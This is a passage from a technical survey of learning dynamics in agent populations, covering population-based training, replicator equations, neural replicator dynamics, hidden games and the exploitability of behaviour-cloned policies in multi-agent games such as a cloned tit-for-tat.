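4. The program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and training continues.

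Copying reproduces the weights, which determine behaviour, without error, so the new network starts with exactly the same policy as the old one. Mutation changes only the hyperparameters, and new behaviour comes from further training. In behaviour cloning, by contrast, copying errors directly change the clone's behaviour.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with training the same number of networks with randomly chosen, fixed hyperparameters. The method raised the best agent's average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance on a set of 3D navigation and puzzle tasks, and from 147 to 181 per cent on four Atari games. Copying both weights and hyperparameters worked better than copying either alone. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, which they attributed to a lack of diversity. Exact copying also quickly spreads networks that explored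 well by chance.

In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) model this process in a large population. The program picks networks to copy with probability proportional to e^F, where F is a network's measured performance, and adds random noise to the copied hyperparameters. They prove that as the number of networks grows and updates become more frequent, with fewer networks in each, the population follows a deterministic equation over any finite time. The proof covers simple gradient descent with constant noise, and requires performance to be bounded and to vary smoothly.

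When training is much faster than copying, the weights settle into a stable distribution for each setting h of the hyperparameters, and only the hyperparameters still evolve. Selection among them then depends on an effective fitness,

F̄(h) = log(average of e^F over networks trained with h).

With weak selection and small mutations, this gives a replicator-mutator equation for hyperparameters, with F̄ as the payoff.

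Effective fitness can rank hyperparameters differently from average performance. If one setting always gives a performance of 1, its effective fitness is 1. If another gives 0 or 1.8 with equal probability, its average is only 0.9 but its effective fitness is 1.26, so the erratic setting spreads. The same bias took Hawk-Dove to 88 per cent Hawks when each recording was weighted by the exponential of its own payoff. Averaging several evaluations before taking the exponential reduces the bias. In an experiment with 500 networks learning to balance a pole on a moving cart, populations learned faster and more steadily when Borghi and colleagues averaged performance over more episodes. These networks copied by rank, so the benefit came from less noisy comparisons, not from removing this bias.

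Borghi and colleagues also prove that if one setting has the highest effective fitness and selection is strong enough, the population's average approaches that setting exponentially fast, to within any chosen tolerance. But performance in their model depends only on a network's own weights and hyperparameters. In a game, performance would also depend on the other networks, so the best setting could change as the population approached it.

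### When agents exchange policies

Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, study copying without a central program. Their agents are simple simulated robots, and a "policy" here is one or two numbers, such as how strongly a robot responds to a force. Each robot keeps a running average of what it has recently experienced, which Jung and colleagues call its memory, and calculates its reward from that. When two robots meet, one becomes the teacher with probability

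½(1 + tanh[a(R_1 − R_2)]),

where R_1 is its own reward, R_2 is the other's and a is a constant. This is the Fermi rule with β = 2a. The other robot copies the teacher's policy and memory exactly. Small random changes to the policies supply mutation.

Jung and colleagues adapt kinetic theory, which physicists developed to describe colliding gas molecules, to calculate how the distribution of policies changes. When selection is weak, the result is again a replicator equation with mutation. Its payoff is not the reward that the designer chose but an effective reward, which is the average reward of the robots currently using a policy. If the designer rewards memories close to a target value, the effective reward of a policy is

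reward at its average memory − variance of its memory.

The robots therefore favour steady policies even if the designer never asked for steadiness.

In one model, robots must learn a mobility that makes them drift at a speed of 2, but higher mobility also makes their motion noisier. The correct mobility is 2, but with a temperature of 0.1 and a memory that lasts one unit of time, the formula predicts that the population settles around 1.95. If the memory lasts only a fifth as long, the predicted value falls to around 1.75, because averaging over a shorter time leaves more noise. Simulations with 2,000 robots agreed closely with the theory.

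Copying more often made the bias worse. A robot that has just copied another also has that robot's memory, so its reward partly reflects the other robot's luck rather than how well the policy works. When the robots copied policies but kept their own memories, the copying rate affected how quickly they learned but not the policies they ended up with. In another model, very frequent copying made the results so erratic that, on average, the population had not reached the correct policy after 5,000 units of time.

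A lower mutation rate makes the final policies more uniform but slows the search. In the simplest case, cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold reduces the final variance of the policies tenfold and makes the search take ten times as long.

Both 2026 theories replace the given reward with an effective one that depends on variability. Exponential selection in Borghi and colleagues' model favours settings with erratic performance, whereas a reward for hitting a target in Jung and colleagues' model penalises erratic policies. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward function alone which policy will spread. In a game, a policy's payoff would also depend on how many other agents use it, but the effective reward in Jung and colleagues' equation doesn't.

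## Neural policies and shared parameters

Jung and colleagues' robots had policies of one or two numbers and copied them exactly. A cloned neural network may have billions of weights, and in every generation a training algorithm searches for values that reproduce the data. Training may stop before the policy matches the data. Because the same weights determine behaviour in every state, a change meant for one state also affects others.

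### Gradient steps and full fits

A network that chooses among actions usually ends in a softmax layer. The network computes a number y_i for each action, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(i) = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j).

Suppose that the old policy took action i with probability p_i and earned u_i from it on average, with an overall average of ū. Payoff-weighted cloning then has a target probability of p_i u_i / ū for action i. The slope of its objective with respect to y_i, with the weights scaled to average one, is the target minus the current probability:

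p_i u_i / ū − π(i).

If training starts from the old network, π(i) is at first equal to p_i. The first gradient step therefore changes each logit by the learning rate times

p_i (u_i − ū) / ū.

Apart from the division by ū, this is the ordinary policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning update that follows the gradient of the expected payoff. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) proved the closely related result that a single gradient step towards the policy prescribed by the replicator equation is a policy gradient step. The fit gives the exact replicator step only if it runs until the gradient is zero. Each logit then changes by log(u_i / ū), which has no factor of p_i.

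The factor p_i has a large effect on rare actions. Suppose an action with probability 0.001 becomes the better of two, with a payoff of 2 against 1. A full fit almost doubles its probability, to about 0.002, while one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises it only to 0.001002. The table shows how many rounds the better action needs to reach a probability of one half, with unlimited new recordings in each round. The last column shows the results for a repair described below, also with a learning rate of 1.

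| Starting probability | Full fits | Single gradient steps | Neural Replicator Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | about 510 | 7 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | about 500,000 | 14 |

Most developers take many gradient steps on each dataset, which gives a result somewhere between the two. But the steps do not bring all actions equally close to their targets. If the better action starts at one half, its target is two thirds, and four steps cover 90 per cent of the distance. If it starts at 0.001, the same progress takes about 740 steps. The developer may not notice the shortfall in this case, because the average loss starts only 0.0004 above its minimum. Stopping early therefore slows the spread of better strategies that are still rare.

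### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Hennes and colleagues show the same weakness in Matching Pennies. The learner wants to match its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measure the learner's regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned over all rounds. Multiplicative weights, which they call Hedge, can keep its regret at 1 or less however long the game lasts. Policy gradient's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the best learning rate for each game length.

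Adding a third action that always loses makes the regret of policy gradient grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of Hedge stays constant. When the opponent switches, the learner is rarely playing tails, so the logit for tails rises slowly. Heads is now a bad choice, but the learner still plays it almost always, so its payoff is close to the learner's average payoff and its logit falls slowly too.

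Their repair, Neural Replicator Dynamics, changes one line of the algorithm. Let θ be the weights, η the learning rate, q(a) the estimated value of action a and v the policy's average value. The two updates are:

policy gradient: θ ← θ + η Σ_a (q(a) − v) ∇π(a),
Neural Replicator Dynamics: θ ← θ + η Σ_a (q(a) − v) ∇y(a).

The second rule follows the gradients of the logits instead of those of the probabilities. If the policy is a table, each logit changes by η(q(a) − v), so the rule becomes multiplicative weights and the factor p_i disappears. But the rule needs a value for every action, including those that rarely appear in the recordings. Hennes and colleagues train a second network to estimate these values, which makes their method reinforcement learning rather than cloning. With cloning alone, one can avoid the factor p_i by training to convergence.

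For tables, the method inherits a guarantee from counterfactual regret minimisation, a poker algorithm that runs a separate learner at each point where a player has to decide. After T updates, a player's regret is at most

S Δ √(2T log A),

where S is the number of these decision points, Δ the range of payoffs and A the largest number of actions at any of them. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs from −1 to 1, this comes to about 0.03 per round after 10,000 updates. As regret per round goes to zero, the players' average policies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Policy gradient has no such guarantee, and in a Rock-Paper-Scissors game with unequal stakes, its average policy stopped improving before it reached equilibrium. Hennes and colleagues used tables there and averaged the results over 100 random starts.

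They also trained networks with 128 hidden units on three card games from *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games. Kuhn poker has 12 decision points, Leduc poker 936 and their version of Goofspiel 2,124. Every 330,000 iterations they reversed the sign of all rewards without resetting the networks, so each network began the next phase with a policy trained on the opposite rewards. Across 40 random initialisations, Neural Replicator Dynamics approached equilibrium faster than policy gradient in all three games and ended with a smaller Nash gap.

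The theorem alone does not explain this success, because it concerns the average of all past policies, and averaging networks is difficult. Instead of averaging, Hennes and colleagues added an entropy term to the action values, which rewards randomness and makes the current policy settle. Both methods used this term, and Neural Replicator Dynamics was less sensitive to its strength.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turned such regularisation into a full procedure for a board game with hidden pieces. It changes the rewards to penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy, then runs the replicator dynamics. The changed game has a single rest point, and the relative entropy to it keeps falling. The next round uses that rest point as its reference policy. In Matching Pennies, with both players starting from a reference policy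 of 99.9 per cent heads, the first round settles at 89.6 per cent heads for one player and 26.3 per cent for the other. This is still far from the even mix, but repeated rounds provably lead to an equilibrium of the original game.

### Interference between states

Neural Replicator Dynamics removes the distortion caused by the softmax, but not the one caused by shared weights. If an animal's logit for escalating is w₁ + w₂ at a full food patch and w₁ at a bare one, a gradient step on data from full patches adds equal amounts to w₁ and w₂. The logit rises by twice that amount at full patches and by that amount at bare ones, although the data contain no bare patches. In larger networks too, the effect of training in one state on the logit in another depends on how far the two logits rely on the same weights. The previous section modelled copying errors as mutations with fixed probabilities,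 but the errors caused by shared weights change with whatever else the network is learning.

With enough data from both kinds of patch, a full fit removes this interference, because two weights can produce any pair of logits. If the network has only one weight for both, the policy must escalate equally often at each. Štrupl and colleagues note that reward-weighted regression then gives each state an importance proportional to how often the policy visits it, multiplied by the state's value. For example, 90 per cent of visits might be to full patches, with a value of 3, and the rest to bare patches, with a value of 1. If the targets are to escalate 90 per cent of the time at full patches and 10 per cent at bare ones, the fitted policy escalates 87 per cent of the time at both, so selection at bare patches has almost no effect on what animals do there.

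### Hidden games

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study zero-sum games in which players choose weights instead of strategies. A function F turns the first player's weights θ into a strategy, and a function G does the same for the second player's weights φ. The payoff is F(θ)ᵀ U G(φ), where U is an ordinary payoff table. They call this a hidden game. The payoff is simple as a function of the strategies but can be very complicated as a function of the weights, and training can adjust only the weights. Their motivation was generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it.

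With two actions per player, let f and g be the probabilities with which the players choose their first action, and let (p, q) be the mixed equilibrium. If both players follow the slopes of their own payoffs, the probabilities change at the rates

df/dt = −v |∇f|² (g − q),
dg/dt = v |∇g|² (f − p),

where v is a constant that depends on the payoff table. The squared slopes |∇f|² and |∇g|² measure how strongly each probability responds to the weights. If f is a sigmoid, the two-action form of softmax with a single logit, then |∇f|² = f²(1 − f)². The replicator equation has f(1 − f) in its place, so rare actions again respond too slowly.

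Flokas and colleagues prove that if the players start at weights from which the equilibrium is reachable, they cycle around it forever. Their time averages still converge to the equilibrium, by much the same argument as for the replicator equation, because dividing the first equation by −v|∇f|² makes its left side the rate of change of a quantity that depends only on f. Three actions that share a softmax do not separate in this way, so the two-action result does not contradict the failure of policy gradient in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

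For larger games, they prove that if each probability is a sigmoid of its own weight, almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start. If training instead takes discrete steps, the quantity that was constant on each loop never decreases, so play cannot converge to the equilibrium unless it starts there.

Training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. In the smallest example, each player has one weight, the equilibrium probabilities are p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, and

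f = 0.8 + 0.2σ(θ), g = σ(φ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The first player can never choose its first action less than 80 per cent of the time, whatever its weight. The second player takes advantage of this, and play approaches f = 0.8 and g = 1. The first player would now gain by lowering f further, but its network cannot represent such a strategy.

A more flexible network can get stuck as well. In Matching Pennies, suppose the player who wants to match chooses heads 70 per cent of the time and the other player 30 per cent. Both would gain from playing heads less often. If payoffs are 1 and −1, the matching player could gain 0.56 by always playing tails, and the other player 0.24. But if their current weights are local minima of f and g, every small change to the weights produces more heads, so training stops. Other weights might produce the equilibrium exactly, but gradient training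 cannot reach them from here. Flokas and colleagues prove that training can get stuck this way from a whole region of starting points, and that using small discrete steps does not prevent it.

### Conditions that restore convergence

Plain gradient training needs some curvature in the hidden game to converge. Neither player settles in an ordinary zero-sum game because payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) proves convergence in continuous time if the hidden game is strictly convex in the minimising player's strategy or strictly concave in the other's, provided the players start where the equilibrium is reachable. In a linear game, the developer can create curvature by penalising large strategies. A weak penalty moves the equilibrium only slightly,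 and a strong one speeds up convergence.

The proof assumes that each output of a network has its own weights, and a softmax does not satisfy this, because raising one logit lowers every other action's probability. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, remove the assumption by changing the update. Let J be the table of derivatives of a player's strategy with respect to its weights, and g the slope of its loss with respect to the strategy. An ordinary small gradient step moves the strategy in the direction

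−J Jᵀ g,

where J Jᵀ is the distortion that the network introduces. Multiplying the weight update by the pseudo-inverse of JᵀJ cancels it. The strategy then moves in the direction −g, as if the player had adjusted it directly. Hennes and colleagues describe their own method as making a similar correction, called a natural gradient, at the softmax layer only. Correcting the whole network is expensive when it is large.

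This cancellation works under two conditions. The network must be able to come arbitrarily close to every strategy, which rules out the network that cannot go below 80 per cent. Small changes to the weights must also be able to move the strategy in every direction, whatever the current weights are, which rules out the traps. Sakos and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, every limit point of the continuous process is a Nash equilibrium if the hidden game is strictly monotone, the many-player version of strictly contractive. Their results on convergence speed also require the network's sensitivity to stay above a fixed minimum. Sigmoids and softmaxes do not satisfy this everywhere, because they become less and less sensitive as a probability approaches zero.

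In the hardest test, 30 agents each decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Each agent controls five numbers, which a fixed network turns into a probability of going. Over 100 random starts, ordinary gradient descent failed to reach the equilibrium, while the corrected version approached it exponentially fast.

Very wide networks can converge without the correction. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) considers two players who each use a network with one hidden layer and take turns making gradient steps. With suitable random initial weights, such networks are very likely to start out sensitive in all directions. The proof shows that the training path from such a start is too short to reach weights where this sensitivity is lost, so play converges exponentially fast.

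But the required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, that is 10 million hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithms. A comparable result for a single network without an opponent needs a width that grows only with n. The hidden game must also be strongly curved for both players, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that under their conditions the starting point is already fairly close to equilibrium. Deep networks and games with more than two players remain open problems.

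### Which classical arguments still hold

Under policy gradient, the relative entropy D, used earlier to prove convergence to evolutionarily stable strategies, is no longer guaranteed to fall. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with 1.5 points for a win and −1 for a loss, the equal mix of the three moves is evolutionarily stable. At 50 per cent Rock, 20 per cent Paper and 30 per cent Scissors, D falls at a rate of 0.012 under the replicator equation but rises at 0.0036 under policy gradient, because the factor p_i gives too much weight to changes in Rock's logit. The population may still converge, but this proof no longer shows that it will. Near the equal mix, p_i is about the same for every move, so paths that start close enough still converge.

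Measuring distance between the weights instead does not help, because many settings of the weights can produce the same policy. Flokas and colleagues' 2021 proof uses a distance that corrects for the network's sensitivity at each point. When they trained a small generative adversarial network, this corrected distance fell steadily, but the ordinary distance between the current strategies and the equilibrium sometimes rose.

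Strict equilibria still attract nearby policies under a tabular softmax, but more slowly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, policy gradient takes 108 units of time to reduce cooperation from 99 to 1 per cent, compared with 9.2 under the replicator equation, because it is slow when either action is rare.

In potential games, more of the convergence guarantee carries over, whatever the network. If each agent has its own weights, the gradient of its payoff with respect to those weights equals the gradient of the potential Φ. In continuous time, gradient training by all agents therefore never lowers Φ, even when many states share the same weights. But training can now stop wherever this gradient is zero, including at the traps described above, so the end point need not be a Nash equilibrium.

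With a neural policy, an absent strategy can reappear, because a softmax with finite logits gives every action some probability. Shared weights can make an action more common in a state where nobody has recently used it, as when training at full patches increased escalation at bare ones. This can bring back a useful strategy, but results about populations limited to their starting strategies no longer apply. In practice, an action with a tiny probability may still be missing from the recordings.

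All these difficulties disappear if the network can represent every target distribution and training reaches it. The theorems about payoff-weighted cloning with unlimited data apply to policies, regardless of which weights produce them. Convergence in potential games and the outward spiral in Rock-Paper-Scissors then carry over unchanged. However, a target distribution exists only for states that appear in the data.

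## States the demonstrators never visit

Players often keep to an equilibrium because of how the others would respond if they deviated. As long as nobody deviates, those responses never happen, so no recording contains them. A clone can therefore match every recorded move and still be easy to exploit.

### A clone of tit-for-tat

Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with larger payoffs than before. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. After every round the game continues with probability 0.9, so it lasts ten rounds on average.

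*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes each simple strategy for that game by three probabilities of cooperating: in the first round, after the opponent has cooperated, and after the opponent has defected. Unconditional cooperation is (1, 1, 1) and unconditional defection is (0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0), which means it cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move.

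Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and earn 30 each on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are nine later rounds on average, so the average total is 14. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns about 26.3 on average. No strategy averages more than 30 against tit-for-tat, so a population of tit-for-tat players is at a Nash equilibrium.

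Now a developer records a million of these games and fits an exact table to them. The clone cooperates in the first round and after the opponent cooperates, just as the demonstrators did. But no demonstrator ever defected, so the data leave the third probability open. If the clone cooperates with probability q after a defection, an opponent who always defects earns

5 + 9 × [5q + (1 − q)] = 14 + 36q.

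This exceeds 30 once q is above 0.44. The usual convention for tables is to assign equal probabilities wherever there are no data. That sets q to one half, and permanent defection then earns 32. Alternating earns about 26.3 + 14.2q, which exceeds 30 once q is above 0.26 and comes to 33.4 when q is one half. No opponent can earn more than 33.4 against the clone with q at one half, so its Nash gap is 3.4.

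A developer who tests the clones on one another won't notice the problem, because they earn 30 each, as the originals did. The difference appears only when defectors are present. Tit-for-tat players earn more than unconditional defectors when defectors make up less than 94 per cent of the population. The clones earn less than the defectors whatever the proportion of each, because a clone earns 4.5 against a defector, while a defector earns 10 against another defector.

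A neural network would fill the gap differently, depending on how it generalises from the states in its training data. If that data contains only cooperation, the network may well cooperate after a defection too. With q equal to 1, an unconditional defector would earn 50.

### The same weakness without cloning

Tit-for-tat is vulnerable in the same way when agents copy one another exactly. Unconditional cooperators earn 30 against tit-for-tat players and against each other, so selection does not favour either strategy and their shares can drift. Suppose that a share c of the population comes to cooperate unconditionally. A rare defector then earns

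50c + 14(1 − c) = 14 + 36c.

This is the formula for the clone with c in place of q, because a random member of this population cooperates after a defection with probability c. Defectors can invade once more than 44 per cent of the population has stopped retaliating. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral newcomer spreads by chance and then lets in a third strategy that could not have invaded on its own. In a large population, drift would need many generations to reach that share, whereas cloning can remove the retaliation in one generation.

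No strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is safe from indirect invasion if the game is likely enough to continue. García and van Veelen explain that every Nash equilibrium has some sequence of newcomers that leads the population away from it, so they expect populations to keep moving between cooperation and defection. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example with 100 agents who occasionally make mistakes. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 1.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral newcomer. Unconditional cooperators can then replace tit-for-tat, because one mistake can make two tit-for-tat players retaliate against each other for a long time. Defectors soon undermine the cooperators.

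Mistakes would help a developer clone tit-for-tat players, even though they hurt the players themselves. If each player made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, a thousand ten-round games would contain well over a hundred accidental defections, along with the other player's reply to most of them. Those replies would give the developer evidence that q should be close to zero.

### Value gap and regret gap

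Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish two measures of how well a clone performs. In their setting, a mediator recommends actions to a group of agents, as an app might suggest routes to drivers, and a learner has to replace the mediator using records of its recommendations. The value gap is the most that any agent loses from the replacement if everyone follows the recommendations. A mediator's regret is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying while the others obey, and the regret gap is the learner's regret minus the original mediator's.

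Let J stand for an agent's expected payoff. The gain from a deviation under the learner is the sum of three terms:

- J(deviating under the learner) − J(deviating under the expert),
- J(deviating under the expert) − J(obeying the expert),
- J(obeying the expert) − J(obeying the learner).

For permanent defection against the tit-for-tat clone, the three terms are 32 − 14 = 18, 14 − 30 = −16 and 30 − 30 = 0, for a total gain of 2. Ordinary imitation learning makes the last term, the value gap, small. It does not control the first term, which depends on what the expert would have done after a deviation that never took place.

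The two gaps are equal when there is only one agent. The best deviation then replaces the policy with an optimal one, whose payoff doesn't depend on the clone, so research on single learners could ignore the distinction.

Tang and colleagues proved that, with several agents, the value gap can be zero while the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game, H. In their example, one agent can leave the recorded path with its first move. The expert's recommendations in the resulting state would make that move unprofitable, but the learner has never seen them. More recordings would not help, because each state and action already occurs exactly as often in the learner's play as in the expert's.

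Conversely, if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function and every possible deviation, the value gap is zero too. For a single known reward function, however, the regret gap can be zero while the value gap is not.

### How much data a clone needs

Freihaut and colleagues turned this weakness into a formula for two-player zero-sum games. Their demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, with policies μ_E and ν_E, and the developer clones each player separately from N recorded games. With probability at least 1 − p,

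Nash gap ≤ C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(SA log²(2S/p) / N).

S is the number of states, A is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, which acts like the 0.9 chance of another round. The factor C is the concentrability coefficient:

C = max d(s; μ, ν_E) / d(s; μ_E, ν_E) + max d(s; μ_E, ν) / d(s; μ_E, ν_E).

Here d(s; μ, ν) is how often state s comes up when the players use μ and ν, with later rounds discounted. The first maximum is over all states and over all policies μ that are best responses to the clone of ν_E. The second is the same with the roles reversed. The coefficient compares the states in the data with the states that come up when an opponent who would exploit the clone as much as possible plays the original demonstrator instead.

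In the tit-for-tat example, the most damaging opponent alternates between cooperating and defecting. Against a real tit-for-tat player, the state "the opponent has just defected" would occur about 47 per cent of the time. The recordings never contain that state, so the ratio C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If mistakes put the demonstrators in that state 1 per cent of the time, C would be about 47. Since the required N grows with the square of C, the developer would need about 2,200 times as much data as if C were one.

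The formula is more useful for this kind of comparison than for choosing N. With four states, two actions, γ = 0.9, p = 0.05 and both ratios equal to one, a million games give a bound of about 23, which is uninformative because the Nash gap can never exceed 20.

Freihaut and colleagues also constructed a game in which even infinite data are not enough to learn an equilibrium. If both players choose the recorded action in the first state, play continues along a harmless path. If either deviates, play moves to a second state, where each player has one safe action. Any other action lets the opponent move to states that reward the opponent in every later round. Deviating against a demonstrator who knows the safe action does not change a player's total reward, so the recorded play is an equilibrium. But the data never include the second state, so whatever a learner does there will be wrong in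 some version of the game, with a Nash gap proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Knowing how actions lead from state to state does not help here, although in Tang and colleagues' example it would have let the learner steer back to familiar states.

### Deviations that only work against a clone

The deviation in that game doesn't lower the deviating player's payoff, even against the original demonstrators. This left open whether cloning is safe when every deviation that doesn't lower the player's payoff stays within the recorded states. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) used a three-state game to prove that it isn't, in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*.

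In the first state, player 2 chooses which of the other two states comes next. In one, both players score zero. In the other, they play a version of Matching Pennies that favours player 1, so at equilibrium player 2 avoids it. The recordings therefore don't show how player 1 would mix the two actions in that state. Player 2 would lose by choosing it against the real player 1, but can gain by choosing it against the clone. Freihaut and colleagues call such a deviation "irrational" because it would be unprofitable against an opponent playing the Nash equilibrium.

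Tit-for-tat has this problem. Every best response to a real tit-for-tat player cooperates throughout, so it never reaches a state the demonstrators never visited. The alternating opponent would give up 3.7 against tit-for-tat but gains 3.4 against the clone.

The relevant coefficient is therefore C_max, which looks at best responses to every possible policy, including every way in which a clone might fill the gaps. For a permitted Nash gap of ε, Freihaut and colleagues show that any method that relies on recordings alone needs at least on the order of

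C_max / ε²

recorded games in the worst case. Cloning needs on the order of C_max² / ε², ignoring factors for the size of the game, so no other method can improve on its dependence on ε. When C_max is infinite, every such method has an expected Nash gap of at least (H − 1)/60 in some game with H rounds, however many recordings there are.

They also tested cloning on a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1, and the players' positions give 72 states. The clone's Nash gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data grew. The gap was smaller when the demonstrators followed a mixture of several equilibria, which covered more of the grid, but it did not disappear.

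A clone can need less coverage when states are similar. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* considers games in which known features describe each state and action, and expected rewards and transitions are linear in those features. The coefficient then measures how well the data cover the relevant combinations of features, rather than every state. It is never larger than C_max and can be finite when C_max is infinite.

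But the features have to be detailed enough to express what the demonstrators would do. If every state has the same features, the new coefficient takes its smallest possible value, one, because the features make all states identical. A clone that relies on those features could not distinguish an opponent who has just cooperated from one who has just defected, so it could not represent tit-for-tat.

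### When a good match is enough

A developer can measure how closely a clone matches its data, but would rather know how exploitable the clone is. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines when a close match guarantees low exploitability. If the demonstrators visit every state and the clone matches the frequency of every combination of state and actions, the clone has the same policy as the demonstrators and a Nash gap of zero. If either condition fails, there is no useful guarantee.

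Some methods match only how often each state occurs. Bergerault and colleagues describe a cooperative game with three states in which the demonstrators visit all three equally often and earn 2/3 per round. A clone that chooses a different pair of actions also visits all three equally often, but earns −1 per round. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the difference in total discounted reward is 16.7, and the Nash gap is at least that large.

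Even knowing the whole game may not help a developer interpret a matching error. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given error is PPAD-hard, even for two-player games with a single round, so in general it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

There is one reassuring case. Suppose that every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other players do. Let ε_BC be the cloning error, which adds up the differences between a clone's action probabilities and its demonstrator's, averages them over the states the demonstrators visit, and takes the largest result for any player. With n players,

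Nash gap ≤ 2nε_BC / (1 − γ)².

With two players, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.4, while total payoffs can differ by as much as 20. The guarantee holds because no deviation can earn more against the clones than the demonstrator's own strategy. Playing that strategy against accurate clones keeps the game almost entirely within the recorded states, so the clones' behaviour elsewhere hardly matters.

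Dominant strategies are a demanding assumption, since they make it unnecessary to respond to the other players at all. Bergerault and colleagues therefore add a term for games without them:

Nash gap ≤ [2nε_BC + δ(ε_BC)] / (1 − γ)².

The function δ limits how much a player's best response can change, in the states the demonstrators visit, when the other players become clones with the given error. It is zero when players have dominant strategies and at most 2, where the bound becomes trivial. For the tit-for-tat clone, δ is 2 even though the error is zero, because the best response in a state where everyone has cooperated changes from certain cooperation to certain defection. A developer would have to know δ to use the bound, and this requires information about the game that the recordings may not contain.

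### Covering the missing states

The most direct remedy is to make the demonstrators visit every state. Tang and colleagues show that if each state makes up at least a fraction β of the expert's visits, the regret gap of a clone is at most on the order of

εuH / β,

where ε is the average cloning error and u is the most that one step can change an agent's later payoff under the expert's policy. The weakness is the division by β. If players reach some state only after ten independent mistakes, each with a probability of one in ten, β is at most one in ten billion.

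Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE removes β from the bound by giving more weight to states that a deviating agent would reach more often than the expert did. It still needs some recordings from every state, because a state with no recordings has no data to reweight.

Full coverage is unnecessary, because the concentrability coefficient involves only states that one player can reach while the other follows the demonstrator's policy. A developer who wants to clone tit-for-tat could let the demonstrators play against a program that moves at random, then clone only the demonstrators' side. The opponent's previous move would be a defection in about 45 per cent of rounds, nearly as often as with the most damaging opponent. In a large game, however, random moves would seldom reach the states where an exploiter could do damage.

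In their first paper, Freihaut and colleagues suggest another condition, that each demonstrator's policy is the unique best response to the other's. Both ratios in the coefficient then equal one in the limit of infinite data. Taken literally, uniqueness already implies coverage. If play never reaches a state, a player can change its policy there without changing its payoff, so its best response isn't unique. This is why tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation tie.

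Entropy regularisation can make best responses unique. It adds a reward for randomness, so players give every action some probability and reach every state that their actions can lead to. But the demonstrators' equilibrium in the game with this extra reward is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Making the reward smaller improves the approximation but makes states off the usual path rarer in the data. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, demonstrators would have to defect occasionally just to show how they respond to defection.

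### Asking the expert

A developer who still has access to the demonstrators can ask what they would do in states that have not occurred naturally. Tang and colleagues' second algorithm, BLADES, tries every possible deviation against the current learner, queries the expert in each state that comes up, and trains on the recommendations. Its regret gap is at most on the order of εuH, without any assumption about coverage. But the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions and 72 states, there are about 5 × 10²¹ deterministic policies.

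Freihaut and colleagues designed two algorithms that avoid this explosion. One of them, MAIL-BRO, relies on an oracle, a separate procedure that computes the best response to any policy. In each round, the oracle finds the most damaging opponent for the current clone. MAIL-BRO plays the two against each other, picks a state they reach, asks the expert for an action there and makes the clone more likely to take that action.

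MURMAIL needs no oracle. It trains an opponent by reinforcement learning to reach states where the clone and the expert differ most, whether or not this earns the opponent anything in the game. Sampling the expert's action twice in the same state gives an unbiased estimate of the squared difference between the clone's and the expert's policies. MURMAIL doesn't need to know the game's rewards, but it takes far more queries.

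The later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, collects its data before cloning. For each state and each step of the game, it trains one player to reach that state at that step while the expert plays the other side. It then records new games using the resulting policies and applies ordinary behaviour cloning to the expert's moves in them. On the grid, the Nash gaps of both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM fell with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer.

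The table shows how the amount of expert data grows as the permitted Nash gap ε shrinks.

| Method | What it requires | Growth with ε | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from recordings | C_max is finite | C_max² / ε² | 4 times as much |
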